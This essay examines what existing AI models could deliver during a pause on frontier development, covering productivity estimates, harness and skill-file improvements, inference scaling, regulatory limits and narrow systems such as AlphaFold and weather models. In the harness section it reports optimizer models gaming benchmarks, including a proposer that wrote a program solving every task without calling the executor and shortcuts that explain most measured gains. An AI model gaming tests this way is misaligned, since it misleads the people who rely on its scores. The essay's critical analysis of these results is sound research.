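| Acemoglu | 4.6% | 27% | 0.14% |

Most of the gap comes from the saving per task. Acemoglu's 27% is based on tools released in 2022 or earlier, and the models of late 2025 must have saved more than that on many tasks. The 80% leaves out most of the time spent checking the output. For the models of late 2025, a gain of between 0.35% and 1% a year looks more plausible than either extreme. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% over the next three years, or a little under 0.5% a year, which is within that range. They presumably expect to be using better models by then, so not all of that gain would come from existing ones.

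Productivity statistics don't yet show how much AI is contributing. US productivity rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The average since 1947 is also 2.1%, and the average since 2019 is 1.8%. In the third quarter alone, productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6%, but only 0.3% in manufacturing, as Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported. Anthropic's doubling would also produce an annual rate of 3.6%, but quarterly figures vary a lot. The yearly figure is consistent with AI adding a few tenths of a point, or nothing.

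### The case for a large overhang

Some people who work closely with AI think these estimates miss most of what existing models could do. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton business school professor who studies AI in the workplace, said in June 2026 that at least five years of change were coming even if development stopped. Fortune (2026) reported in January that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had written that AI tools are powerful but most people and companies use them in shallow ways.

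OpenAI tried to measure the mismatch that month in *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026). It compared how many reasoning tokens subscribers on the same $20-a-month plan used. These tokens are the text a model generates while working through a problem before it answers. Subscribers at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median subscriber, and OpenAI's own staff used 15 times as many. Among active users of the version sold to large companies, 19% had never tried data analysis and 14% had never used a reasoning model. In a survey of 9,000 workers at nearly 100 companies, those who used the more advanced features reported saving more time.

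A sevenfold gap between heavy and typical users does not by itself show that typical users are missing much value. Heavy users may simply have jobs full of hard questions, in which case teaching the median subscriber to use reasoning models would save that person little time. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* similarly complains that OpenAI equates heavier reasoning with higher productivity, and that OpenAI would benefit most if people used more of it. OpenAI says heavy users also take seven times the computing power, so closing the gap would be expensive.

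Anthropic's usage data are better evidence because they compare the same model in different software. The June 2026 Economic Index report (Anthropic, 2026) compared ordinary chat with Claude Code, a harness that lets the model work through a long task on its own. The typical blog post took 13 exchanges in chat, but in Claude Code the typical user gave one instruction. Across all kinds of work, the amount of decision-making users left to the model was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code on a five-point scale, and much of the gap remained when both groups used the same model. People who choose Claude Code may be more willing to delegate, and delegating a decision doesn't make the result better. Still, the gap suggests that software and habits leave some of a model's ability unused.

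In the same report's survey of about 9,700 Claude users, respondents said AI could already do more of their work than Anthropic sees people in their occupations using it for. That gap is an overhang, although the respondents were regular Claude users and about 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers. Nearly six in ten also expected AI to be able to do a larger share of their work within a year. If they are right, stronger models will widen the gap faster than most firms can close it.

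### The case that benchmarks overstate what models can do

An overhang could also look large because people have overestimated the models. The writer Ramez Naam argued this in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026). The evaluation group METR measures the length of tasks AI can complete at a given success rate, based on how long a person would need for them. Naam compared estimates based on this benchmark with figures OpenAI and Google have released about their internal AI use. For the same models, at an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

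The benchmark-based estimate for the best models available on September 1 was 26.7 hours. Naam says this is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which would make those figures about 12 and 9 minutes. The proposed explanation is that benchmark designers need tasks with a clear right answer, which much real work lacks.

Naam's comparison has weaknesses, several of which the article discusses. The 26.7 hours is converted from a general index of benchmark scores, not measured directly. Anthropic has released less data, and its models may do better. Some of the tasks inside the companies may be impossible for anyone, which would lower the models' success rate without showing that they are worse than people. Researchers at AI companies also probably give their models harder and stranger work than most offices would.

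But even if the internal figures are too low by a factor of five, models would be 80% reliable only on tasks of up to about an hour. It therefore seems unlikely that firms could get vast amounts of additional value just by letting models work alone. The one-hour limit conflicts less with Anthropic's 1.4-hour tasks, because a person in those conversations could correct the model along the way. Existing models can be very useful under supervision and still be unreliable without it, so the value left in them depends heavily on how much supervision people can provide.

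People at Anthropic are already running short of time to read what their AI agents produce. Wilmers and colleagues found that even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read all of it. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents, which also takes time.

### Why diffusion is slow

Factory owners gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors, because they kept the old layout, in which one central shaft drove every machine. The large gains came decades later, after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor around the flow of work. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, use this history in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) to argue that AI will spread only as fast as people and institutions change, however fast the models improve. They distinguish between improving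 AI methods, building useful products, and the slower process of organizations adapting to those products.

In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson describe how redesigning work around a new technology distorts productivity statistics. Suppose a firm with 100 workers takes five of them off their usual jobs for a year to redesign its work around AI. Output falls by about 5% with the same staff, so measured productivity falls too. The firm has produced a better way of working, but national accounts mostly don't count it. When the redesign starts to work, output rises and productivity seems to jump, so a graph of measured productivity dips and then climbs, like the letter J. The economists calculate that US productivity in 2017 would have been almost 16% above the official level if the hidden investment that went with computers and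 software had been counted.

Flat productivity in 2026 is therefore compatible with either a large or a small gain later, since a firm that wastes a year on a useless redesign shows the same dip as one whose redesign eventually succeeds. The reports of reorganization in *Working with AI* make a large gain more credible, but those companies are all Anthropic customers and are probably ahead of other firms.

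Reorganization is slow partly because a process can go only as fast as its slowest step. In Anthropic's example, AI can write a home inspector's report, but the inspector still has to drive to the house. Even with faster reports, a firm that wants more inspections has to change how it schedules visits or hire more inspectors.

Access to data is another obstacle. A model can't help with a patient whose records are in software it has no permission to open, and some of what a good employee knows isn't written down. AI labor looks better suited to fixing missing connections like these than to removing the other obstacles.

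Problems of reliability and liability tend to occur together. Fleurique Franke, a Dutch doctor in OpenAI's report, has ChatGPT draft replies to patients from national guidelines, and estimates that this saves a third of her time. She still reviews every reply. Her clinics have about 4,300 patients, and she would keep reviewing every reply even if the model were right 99% of the time, as long as she remained responsible for the other 1%. For AI to save more of her time, someone would have to decide who is liable when an unreviewed reply harms a patient.

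Regulation slows adoption most where mistakes can kill, often with good reason. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool that the health software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in real use it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

British companies say AI saves their staff time, but small firms struggle with the cost, the technology and the training, according to Business Quarter's *British businesses report productivity gains from AI* (2026). That may change only gradually, because a firm with four employees can rarely spare one to redesign its work.

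The cost of restraint depends on which of these obstacles is holding firms back. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes and might be able to use old software without help, so firms held back by unreliable AI lose something by waiting for it. But it would not change who is liable, speed up a regulator or visit a house in person. Where those are the obstacles, the next model would also go largely unused for a while, and Nardo's claim that slow absorption keeps the cost of waiting low is strongest.

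In Anthropic's estimate, software developers account for 19% of the total gain, the most of any occupation, and they can adopt a new model within days. Health care contributes little, partly because few of its tasks appear in the conversations. But Bostrom argues for haste because people will die waiting. The gains that matter most to those people are in medicine, where reviews, trials and liability would delay the benefits of both existing and future models.

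## What can AI labor do to release that value, and when does it become a capability gain?

AI can do much of the work between approvals, though it can't take responsibility for errors or replace patients in clinical trials. Suppose a hospital wants an existing model to draft the letters patients take home after a stay. The model already writes good letters, but the hospital still has to connect it to the records, make sure it gets the facts right, and persuade doctors to use it.

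An AI agent could start with the records software, which may be so old that no other program can query it. The agent can read the old code, write a connector that fetches a patient's notes, and test the connector on made-up patients. It can then clean the data by merging duplicate records, converting units and flagging medication lists that contradict the notes. Next it can write and test the harness, including checks that suit the task. One check could compare every drug and dose in a draft with the prescription record and send the draft back if they differ. The agent can also write the model's instructions, prepare training material for the staff, and assemble the test results that a regulator or the hospital's safety board will want.

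People stay involved at nearly every step. A person has to decide which of two contradictory medication lists is right, and nurses who have never used the system need time to practice, however good the manual is.

### Using cheaper models for the easy steps

Running costs also limit how widely people use existing models. Mane (2026), in *How to cut the cost of running AI agents*, cites a study in which an average coding task done by an agent used about 1,200 times as many tokens as an average exchange in a coding chat. (Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write.) By another estimate in the article, text the model reads accounts for about 85% of the cost of a typical agent session, because the harness resends the instructions, tool descriptions and conversation at every step. Mane recommends keeping frontier models for the steps that need judgment and sending the rest to cheaper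 models.

The savings can be large. In *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost*, Nambiar (2026) tested models on a benchmark of banking tasks, adapting the instructions to each model's weaknesses and, in one configuration, passing difficult situations to a larger model. At 7% of the cost, a bank that spent $1 million a year on inference would save $930,000.

However, that figure excludes developers' time, and the method requires a way to tell successful runs from failed ones. AI labor could take over much of the developers' work, as the proposal intends. Recognizing failure is harder in some fields than in others. A bank can check whether a transfer reached the right account, but a mistake in a discharge letter may go unnoticed for months.

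In *Inference-Time Distillation*, Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues show a model relevant worked examples, then use the consistency of its answers to decide when to send a harder case further up a chain of models. This check doesn't require a known right answer. It works when the model's mistakes vary from one attempt to the next, but if the model makes the same mistake every time, its answers agree and the mistake gets through.

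Companies can also fine-tune a small model, which means training it further on examples from their own work. *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model fine-tuned at the investment firm Bridgewater on data that experts had labelled. It beat frontier models at filtering financial documents for useful information, at a fraction of the cost. *FinRAG-12B* (Katerenchuk, Duboue and Evanini) describes a model trained on just 143 million tokens to answer banking questions with citations, which more than 40 financial institutions have deployed. *Domain-Adapted Hybrid Mamba–Attention SLM for Legal Billing Review* (Gattupalli) points out that most of the evidence for such models comes from tasks as simple as pulling one field out of a document.

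### A tenfold speed-up that saves eight months

To estimate how much sooner AI labor would get the hospital its letters, suppose the whole rollout takes 24 months when people do all the work. The figures below are invented.

| Step | Months of work AI can do | Months of waiting on people |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting the records software | 3 | 2 |
| Cleaning the data | 2 | 1 |
| Writing the harness and checks | 2 | 1 |
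| Instructions and staff training | 1 | 4 |
| Safety and legal approval | 1 | 4 |
| Budgets and contracts | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 9 | 15 |

If AI does its nine months of work ten times faster, that work takes 0.9 months. The 15 months of waiting remain, so the rollout takes 15.9 months and the speed-up is 24 / 15.9, or about 1.5. Computer scientists know the general rule as Amdahl's law. When a share *a* of a job goes *k* times faster, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

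1 / ((1 − a) + a / k)

Here *a* is 9/24. Even if AI did its part instantly, the rollout would take 15 months, a speed-up of 1.6.

Once the hospital has this help, a better model would shorten the schedule only slightly. A model that worked 100 times faster than people, rather than 10 times, would save another 0.8 months. It might also write better letters once the system was running.

Shortening the wait would save more time. If a complete, well-tested file spared the hospital a three-month round of questions from its safety board, the rollout would take 12.9 months. But AI could also lengthen the queue. If every hospital can prepare its file ten times faster, the same number of reviewers will have more files to read.

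If AI labor cut a rollout from 24 months to 16, a rollout that began on the first day of an 18-month pause in frontier development would finish two months before the pause ended instead of six months after. It still wouldn't finish within the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes. If the whole economy adopted AI 1.5 times as fast, a gain of 0.35% to 1% a year from existing models would become roughly 0.5% to 1.5%. That is worth having, but AI labor would add at most about half a percentage point over a one-year pause.

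Businesses with less waiting gain far more. A software firm whose rollout involves eight months of work and one month of waiting would finish in 1.8 months instead of nine, five times as fast. So AI labor speeds up adoption most where adoption was already easy, including at AI companies.

### Improving a model without retraining it

AI labor can also make a model, such as the hospital's, more capable without changing its weights, the numbers that developers set in training. In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed ways of improving models cheaply after training, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They expressed each gain as the increase in training compute that would have had the same effect. Most gains were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Developers have since built many of these techniques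 into the models themselves, so these figures probably overstate the gains still available to others.

Models now often write harnesses for other models. One model, the executor, attempts a set of tasks. A second, the proposer, reads the transcripts and scores, then edits the prompts, tools or code around the executor. After several rounds, researchers keep the harness with the best score.

Several experiments this year improved harnesses automatically. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (2026) traces an agent's failures to flaws in the harness and repairs them. *Self-Harness* (2026) accepts an edit only if it doesn't make the agent worse on a second set of tasks. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong models write harnesses for weaker ones, and *Reinforcement Building* (2026) applies the idea to agents that repair security flaws.

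| Task | Model, unchanged throughout | Success before | Success after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant questions | Gemini 3 Pro | 69.4% | 83.9% | *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* |
| Everyday tasks in simulated apps | GLM-5 | 44.4% | 85.0% | *Self-Harness* |
| Reasoning about what other people believe | GPT-5.4-mini | 49% | 91% | Qian and colleagues |
| Repairing security flaws | Gemma-4-E4B | 4.0% | 20.2% | *Reinforcement Building* |

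The first three rows are among the better results in their studies. The average gain across all tasks and models in *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* was 11.1 points.

A higher score may also have causes that would be no use to a hospital. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, split each gain, ΔS, into three parts:

ΔS = O + T + G

O is the part of the gain that disappears when the researchers disable shortcuts tied to the particular test. T is what the old harness gains when it is given as much inference as the new one. G is the rest, and is an upper limit on how much came from better design. One small model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in open-source software, rose by 27.1 points. About 6 points came from shortcuts and another 6 from extra inference, which leaves at most 15 for better design.

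Across 21 cases with clear gains, shortcuts explained 54% of the improvement on average and extra inference explained 14%, leaving at most a third for improvements that might carry over to new tasks. In a simulated home where the executor had to find and move household objects, one proposer wrote a 503-line program that solved every task in the search set without calling the executor. Results were much better in software repair, where most cases showed little sign of shortcuts, but some of the new harnesses still did worse than the old ones on new tasks.

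A hospital might be glad to have a program that bypasses the model, even if that seems like cheating. If part of a discharge letter follows fixed rules, ordinary code can write that part cheaply and get it right every time. Qian and colleagues found that most of their gains came this way, from moving unreliable reasoning into code, sorting questions by type and enforcing the answer format. The small model hadn't become better at reasoning, because a stronger model had worked out the structure of the task in advance and written it down.

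Stronger models seem to need less of this help, at least in coding. In figures from *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), the developer's own harness beat a minimal one on SWE-bench Verified by 11 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, but by only 2 with the later Gemini 3 Pro. Those comparisons weren't tightly controlled. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three finished harnesses and also repeated runs with nothing changed. Swapping the harness typically changed the result on 13% of the hardest tasks, but so did rerunning the same one. On a larger set of easier tasks, the harness that sends the model the most text and the one that sends the least differed by an average of 0.2 points. The choice of harness affected cost more, since one model cost three to four times as much to run in the most expensive harness as in the cheapest.

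There were exceptions, such as a harness that trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another. Liu and Han compared general-purpose products, while the loops in the table tuned a harness to one kind of task. A hospital that buys an expensive general harness for a strong model may get little for its money, but tuning a harness to its own letters could still be worthwhile.

### Written instructions and second attempts

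Written instructions seem to keep helping even the stronger models. A skill file is a document, sometimes with scripts attached, that tells an agent how to do a kind of job. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents skill files that human experts had selected for 87 tasks, and the average success rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. In the same harness, GLM 5.1 with skill files succeeded on more tasks (58.4%) than the stronger GPT-5.5 did without them (51.5%). But GPT-5.5 also gained 15.8 points from the files. The gains were largest in natural science, at 28.8 points. They were only 11.6 points in software engineering, probably because developers have already trained models heavily on software.

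AI labor can write good instructions when it also has a way to find out whether they work. In three of the setups, Li and colleagues had agents write their own skill files before starting, without testing them, and success fell 8 to 12 points below what agents achieved with no files. Some files contained mistakes stated as fact, and the agents never opened others. *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) got a better result by having an agent write a skill file, watch another agent use it, diagnose the failures and revise. Agents succeeded on 60.7% of tasks with these files, against 56.4% with human-made ones.

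Even good skill files are less useful when an agent has to find them. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that success dropped substantially as the tests became more realistic, first by having agents decide which files to open and then by adding irrelevant files to the choices. A hospital with a thousand skill files would also need a person or an agent to keep them organized.

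A reliable check on the output makes it possible to retry failures. If a model gets a letter right half the time, and each attempt is independent, then two attempts give a 75% chance of at least one good letter and four give 94%. The hospital tries again only when an attempt fails, so it pays for fewer than two attempts per letter on average. But suppose the check lets through one in ten bad letters. For every 100 drafts, it passes the 50 good ones and 5 bad ones, so about one accepted letter in eleven is wrong, however many attempts the hospital allows. A better check would lower that share.

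### Paying for more inference

A developer can also let the model work for longer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. AISI also reports that each doubling of the budget adds about the same amount to the success rate on its hacking tests, so three such gains require eight times the original budget, and six require 64 times.

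The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a developer who uses a tenth of the training compute needs about 25 times (10^1.4) as much inference compute to match performance. Developers pay for training once, but they pay for inference on every task. Performance also levelled off beyond a certain number of tokens in every period the study covers. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) likewise notes sharply diminishing returns on METR's measure of task length. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that newer models usually do better than older ones with very large inference budgets. Buying more inference therefore can't replace new models indefinitely.

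A commenter on the LessWrong post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, writing about GPT-5, guessed that spending as much on inference as on a person's wages, or far more, might effectively give users the abilities of later models 6 to 12 months early. The commenter thought the price made this somewhat impractical.

The guess looks reasonable under MIRI's exchange rate between training and inference compute. If developers quadrupled the compute in their largest training runs each year, matching a year of growth would take about seven times as much inference (4^1.4). Training methods also improve, so the real figure would be higher. During a short pause, a customer with an important problem could make up for much of the delay by paying for more inference. Over five years, this would be prohibitively expensive and might not work at all.

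### The layers that a training pause leaves free

Charlie Guthmann, who later asked what a year's pause would cost, thinks these methods leave a large gap in proposals to halt new data centers. Guthmann (2026), in *Moratoriums Only Freeze Half the Stack*, divides an AI system's abilities into six layers:

1. Pre-training on huge amounts of text.
2. Post-training, which turns the raw model into a useful assistant.
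3. Inference, including how long the model reasons.
4. The harness.
5. The context, meaning the instructions, skill files and documents the model sees.
6. The surrounding world, such as databases and office procedures that people have redesigned for AI agents.

A moratorium on data centers restricts the bottom three layers but has little effect on the top three. Anyone can write a skill file on a laptop, and inspectors have no practical way to find it. Testing new harnesses takes some inference compute, but far less than training a frontier model.

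Guthmann also cautions that the easiest gains probably come first, and that the whole effort might improve a fixed model's effective capability by a factor of two or three, not ten, but doesn't specify the unit. If it means tasks two or three times as long, the gain would equal less than a year of recent progress, since the task length METR measures has lately doubled every few months. That is close to the commenter's 6 to 12 months, though both numbers are guesses.

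The newer measurements support part of the argument. Skill files clearly help fixed models, and connecting old software should let them do work they can't do at all today. Liu and Han's results suggest that the harness layer helps strong models less with coding than Guthmann thought in February. Inference is also less restricted than the scheme implies, because a halt to new data centers leaves the existing ones running.

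The freedom to improve the upper layers during a pause is both the attraction of the proposal to use AI labor and the problem with it. The hospital can keep improving its connectors and instructions, which belong to those layers, but people with worse intentions can keep improving theirs too.

### When better use becomes more dangerous use

The hospital's connector doesn't help anyone outside the hospital do anything dangerous. The harness in *Reinforcement Building* is harder to classify. It made a small model five times as successful at repairing security flaws, even when the optimizer could not see the developers' own fixes. The gain reached 36 points when the optimizer could see them. Much of the improvement came from instructions and tools for reading source code, editing it and checking whether a flaw was gone. These help defenders, but attackers also want to read code and check whether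 a flaw still works.

Extra inference requires even less adaptation. AISI had seven models attack simulated networks, one of which required 32 steps for a complete attack. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the person running the model. Using newer models made a bigger difference. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps, while Opus 4.6, released about a year and a half later, completed 9.8. In this test, a pause in training would have prevented most, but not all, of the increase in danger.

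The other worry is AI research, because a method that speeds it up could shorten the delay that restraint is supposed to create. The evidence is mixed. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) tested agents on machine-learning engineering. Letting the model run code and read files helped a great deal. Beyond that, elaborate systems with search procedures or teams of agents did no better with frontier models than a single agent. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents that train other models. Giving them more tokens helped on easier tasks, but on harder ones they used the tokens to refine a poor strategy instead of finding a better one.

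Tao and colleagues' method is more worrying because it is so general. Their agent follows written instructions for improving skill files, and it uses the same procedure to improve those instructions. Without this second step, success on the office, science and software tasks fell from 60.7% to 55.9%. They also applied the method to GPU kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on AI chips, and got an average speed-up of 1.62 times on three test problems. Faster kernels make a hospital's inference cheaper, but they also let a lab train more with the same chips.

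A small loop like this is far from an intelligence explosion, since the underlying model stays the same and a gain of four or five points is modest. Still, the example suggests that we can tell the two kinds of work apart by whether an improvement carries over to other tasks. A check on doses in discharge letters is useless for anything else, while a procedure that improves any skill file, or a harness that makes an agent better at any long task, also helps with hacking and AI research. Engineers usually value methods that carry over, and Ding and colleagues treat failure to carry over as a defect. But an improvement that works only in one hospital is safer for someone trying to lower the cost of restraint without undermining it.

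*We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* raises the related problem that anyone who studies how much a model could do with better prompts and tools also learns how to make it do more. The techniques will probably work on later models too. If a pause is spent developing general methods, capabilities could therefore jump further when it ends, because the next model could use those methods immediately. The results for strong coding models suggest that some of this work would be obsolete by then, though skill files and connections to old software would probably remain useful.

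### Where should a limit apply?

A rule for restraint has to put the boundary somewhere, and the choice determines which projects can continue. Three possible limits would treat the examples in this way:

| Project | Limit on training compute | Limit on measured capability | Limit on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting hospital records | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| A harness for repairing security flaws | Allowed | Depends on whether testers include the harness | Allowed for defenders |
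| A tenfold token budget for hacking | Allowed | Depends on the testers' token budget | Forbidden |
| Faster kernels for AI chips | Allowed | Probably allowed | Forbidden in frontier AI research |

A limit on training compute is the easiest to enforce, because large training runs need many chips and a lot of power. It also leaves deployment almost unrestricted. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training *FinRAG-12B*'s 12 billion parameters on 143 million tokens took about 10^19 operations. EU law presumes that a general model poses systemic risk above 10^25, a million times more. The limit's weakness is that it doesn't cover what happens after training. MIRI concludes that heavier inference doesn't completely break such limits, since the best performance still takes both large training runs and large inference budgets. But heavier inference does weaken them,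 because a model somewhat below the limit can match one above it at a higher running cost.

The rule would also have to count post-training. One participant in the LessWrong discussion says that xAI used about as much computing power on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on its pre-training. By that estimate, a limit that covered only pre-training would have missed about half of the total. Any exemption for fine-tuning would need a cap low enough to exclude reinforcement learning on that scale.

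A limit on measured capability is closer to what people fear, and in principle it covers harnesses and inference too. But the result depends on how hard the testers try. In AISI's suite of short hacking tasks, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget reached 10 million tokens or more. A tester who stopped at 1 million would have concluded that the models couldn't solve them. Harnesses also change too often for anyone to repeat a full evaluation with each release. Liu and Han cite a study that found popular ones had more than two releases a day.

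Testers can instead set the limit below the dangerous level, to leave room for later improvements. Companies have been vague about how much room they leave. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company 25% on explaining how it accounts for such improvements, and 0% on stating how often it would repeat its tests as effective computing power grew. If the forum estimate is about right, the margin should cover at least 6 to 12 months of ordinary progress, and more for small models, which can gain the most from a good harness.

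A limit on use fits the proposal best, because it lets hospitals use the strongest existing models while barring their use for hacking and frontier AI research. Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait is a limit of this kind, since it would let a company sell a new model before using it to build the next one. Such limits are hard to enforce. A company can refuse prohibited requests that come through its own servers if it can recognize them, but a request for a faster kernel may look the same whether it comes from a hospital supplier or a rival lab. A developer also can't refuse requests to a model once its weights are public.

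*We need a hardware moratorium now*, another LessWrong post, argues for limiting hardware because of this weakness. It cites estimates that open models trail the frontier by an average of three to 15 months, depending on the measure, so rules that bind only the leading labs would soon fail. A halt to chip production would slow both training and misuse. It would also restrict inference, which the hospital needs for its letters and AI agents need to build the connectors. Of all the limits, this one would most undercut the plan to make up for slower progress by using existing models more.

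For that plan, it looks more promising to cap training compute and ban the use of the strongest models to develop stronger ones, with capability tests to catch what those two measures miss. The ban is most practical inside the few companies that train frontier models, where outside evaluators could see what the agents are working on. Governments could then freely fund connectors, data cleaning and task-specific checks, while treating general methods for improving agents as cautiously as a new model.

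## Can narrow systems supply the benefits people want from stronger general models?

Narrow systems have the same advantage as the hospital's dose check, on a larger scale. Google DeepMind's weather models now give about an extra day's warning of a hurricane, and improving those forecasts doesn't make an AI better at hacking or AI research.

A weather model is narrow because it was trained on records of past weather, can output only numbers that describe the atmosphere, and has no goal that outlasts the forecast. Narrowness has little to do with size: Evo 2, a narrow 2025 model that reads and writes DNA, has 40 billion parameters. Training it on about nine trillion letters of genetic code took roughly 2 × 10^24 operations, more than training many chatbots has taken.

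In weather forecasting and protein modeling, methods have mostly passed from general AI to narrow systems. Models in both fields use techniques that researchers first developed for translating text and generating images. If frontier research slowed, builders of narrow systems would keep the techniques they have but might get fewer new ones.

### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can attach to it. Finding a protein's shape in the laboratory can take months or years. John Jumper and colleagues at DeepMind described a much faster method in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021).

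AlphaFold 2, the system in that paper, starts from the sequence of amino acids and looks up related sequences in other species, which contain a clue about the protein's shape. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, because otherwise they would no longer fit together. The network keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids and revises it repeatedly. It compares the pairs within groups of three amino acids, because if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C. A final stage turns the table into three-dimensional coordinates, and the network runs the result through the whole process three more times. It also gives each amino acid a confidence score, so biologists know which parts of the structure to trust.

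DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had deposited in a public archive over half a century, plus some of the network's own most confident predictions. Training took about a week and a half on 128 cores of Google's AI chips. In a blind contest in 2020, its typical error in predicting a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

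AlphaFold 3, from 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules, which include most drugs. Boltz-2, an open model released in 2025 by researchers at MIT and the company Recursion, estimates how tightly a drug candidate binds. It is nearly as accurate as detailed physical simulations and about a thousand times faster.

Biologists have clearly benefited from AlphaFold. DeepMind has published more than 200 million predicted protein structures, and by its count over three million researchers have used them. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. The benefit to patients is harder to find. AlphaFold mostly predicts a single static shape, does poorly on the floppy parts of proteins, and often can't predict the effect of a small mutation. Knowing the shape of a drug's target is also only one early step in developing the drug.

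### Weather forecasts

Conventional forecasters solve the equations of atmospheric physics on a supercomputer. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) described a model that learns from past weather instead. It covers the globe with about a million grid points, up to 28 kilometers apart, and stores 227 values at each, such as temperature, wind and humidity at different heights. Given the weather now and six hours ago, the model predicts the weather six hours ahead. It then uses that prediction as input for the next step, and 40 steps make a ten-day forecast.

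DeepMind trained GraphCast on 39 years of weather data, using 32 chips for about four weeks. Even if the chips had run at top speed, they would have performed about 2 × 10^22 operations, less than 1/400 of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A cap on training compute aimed at frontier models would not restrict systems like this.

GraphCast's weakness was that its forecasts were blurry, because its developers trained it to minimize squared error. If a storm is equally likely to hit either of two cities, the forecast with the lowest average error shows a weak storm over both. An emergency planner needs to see the two scenarios separately, with the probability of each.

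GenCast (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) forecasts the weather using diffusion, the method behind many image generators. It starts from random noise and refines it, step by step, into a plausible state of the weather 12 hours later. Different noise gives a different scenario, so 50 runs give a range of possible futures. If preparing for extreme heat costs a twentieth of the damage it prevents, preparing pays whenever the chance of such heat is above 5%. Under that assumption, Price and colleagues found that a day-ahead GenCast forecast had 1.9 times the economic value of one from the leading physics-based ensemble, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

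Refining noise many times is slow. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, replaced it with a single pass through a network called FGN, which 32 random numbers nudge toward one scenario or another. In training, the network makes two forecasts, x₁ and x₂, for the same place and time. With y as the actual weather, its score is

½ (|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½ |x₁ − x₂|

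and lower is better. The first part penalizes error, and the second gives credit for forecasts that differ. Suppose the temperature will be either 20 or 30 degrees, with equal odds. A network that always hedges with 25 scores 5. One that guesses 20 half the time and 30 half the time scores 2.5 on average, so training favors distinct scenarios over blur.

| System | Parameters | Time per forecast on one chip | Accuracy |
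|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | 37 million | Under 1 minute for 10 days | Beat the best single physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures |
| GenCast | 57 million | 8 minutes for 15 days | Beat the best physics-based ensemble on 97% of 1,320 measures |
| FGN | 180 million in each of four networks | Just under 1 minute for 15 days | Beat GenCast on most measures |

Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (August 2026) reported that a version trained on nearly 5,000 historical storms as well as global weather forecast cyclones three days ahead as accurately as earlier models did two days ahead. An advance of that size would normally take about a decade. Forecasters used to need a coarse global model for a storm's path and a fine local one for its strength. The new model predicts both from fairly coarse data, and its developers don't fully understand how.

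The clearest practical benefit so far came in October 2025, when the model predicted that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly and strike Jamaica. Google's *Ask a Scientist* credits the extra day of warning with letting the authorities make life-saving preparations. Google has an interest in that account and does not estimate how many lives the warning saved, but outside experts agree that the model is accurate. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, the meteorologist Michael Lowry wrote in September that the model was beating even the official US track forecasts in the Atlantic and Pacific (Lowry, 2026).

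DeepMind's hurricane model still has gaps. When Hurricane Isaias formed in October 2026, the model correctly predicted from the start that it would head for the Florida Panhandle, while conventional models first predicted Louisiana. But *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that the US National Hurricane Center's blend of several models did better on the storm's strength. People at the center still weigh the models against one another and decide what to tell the public.

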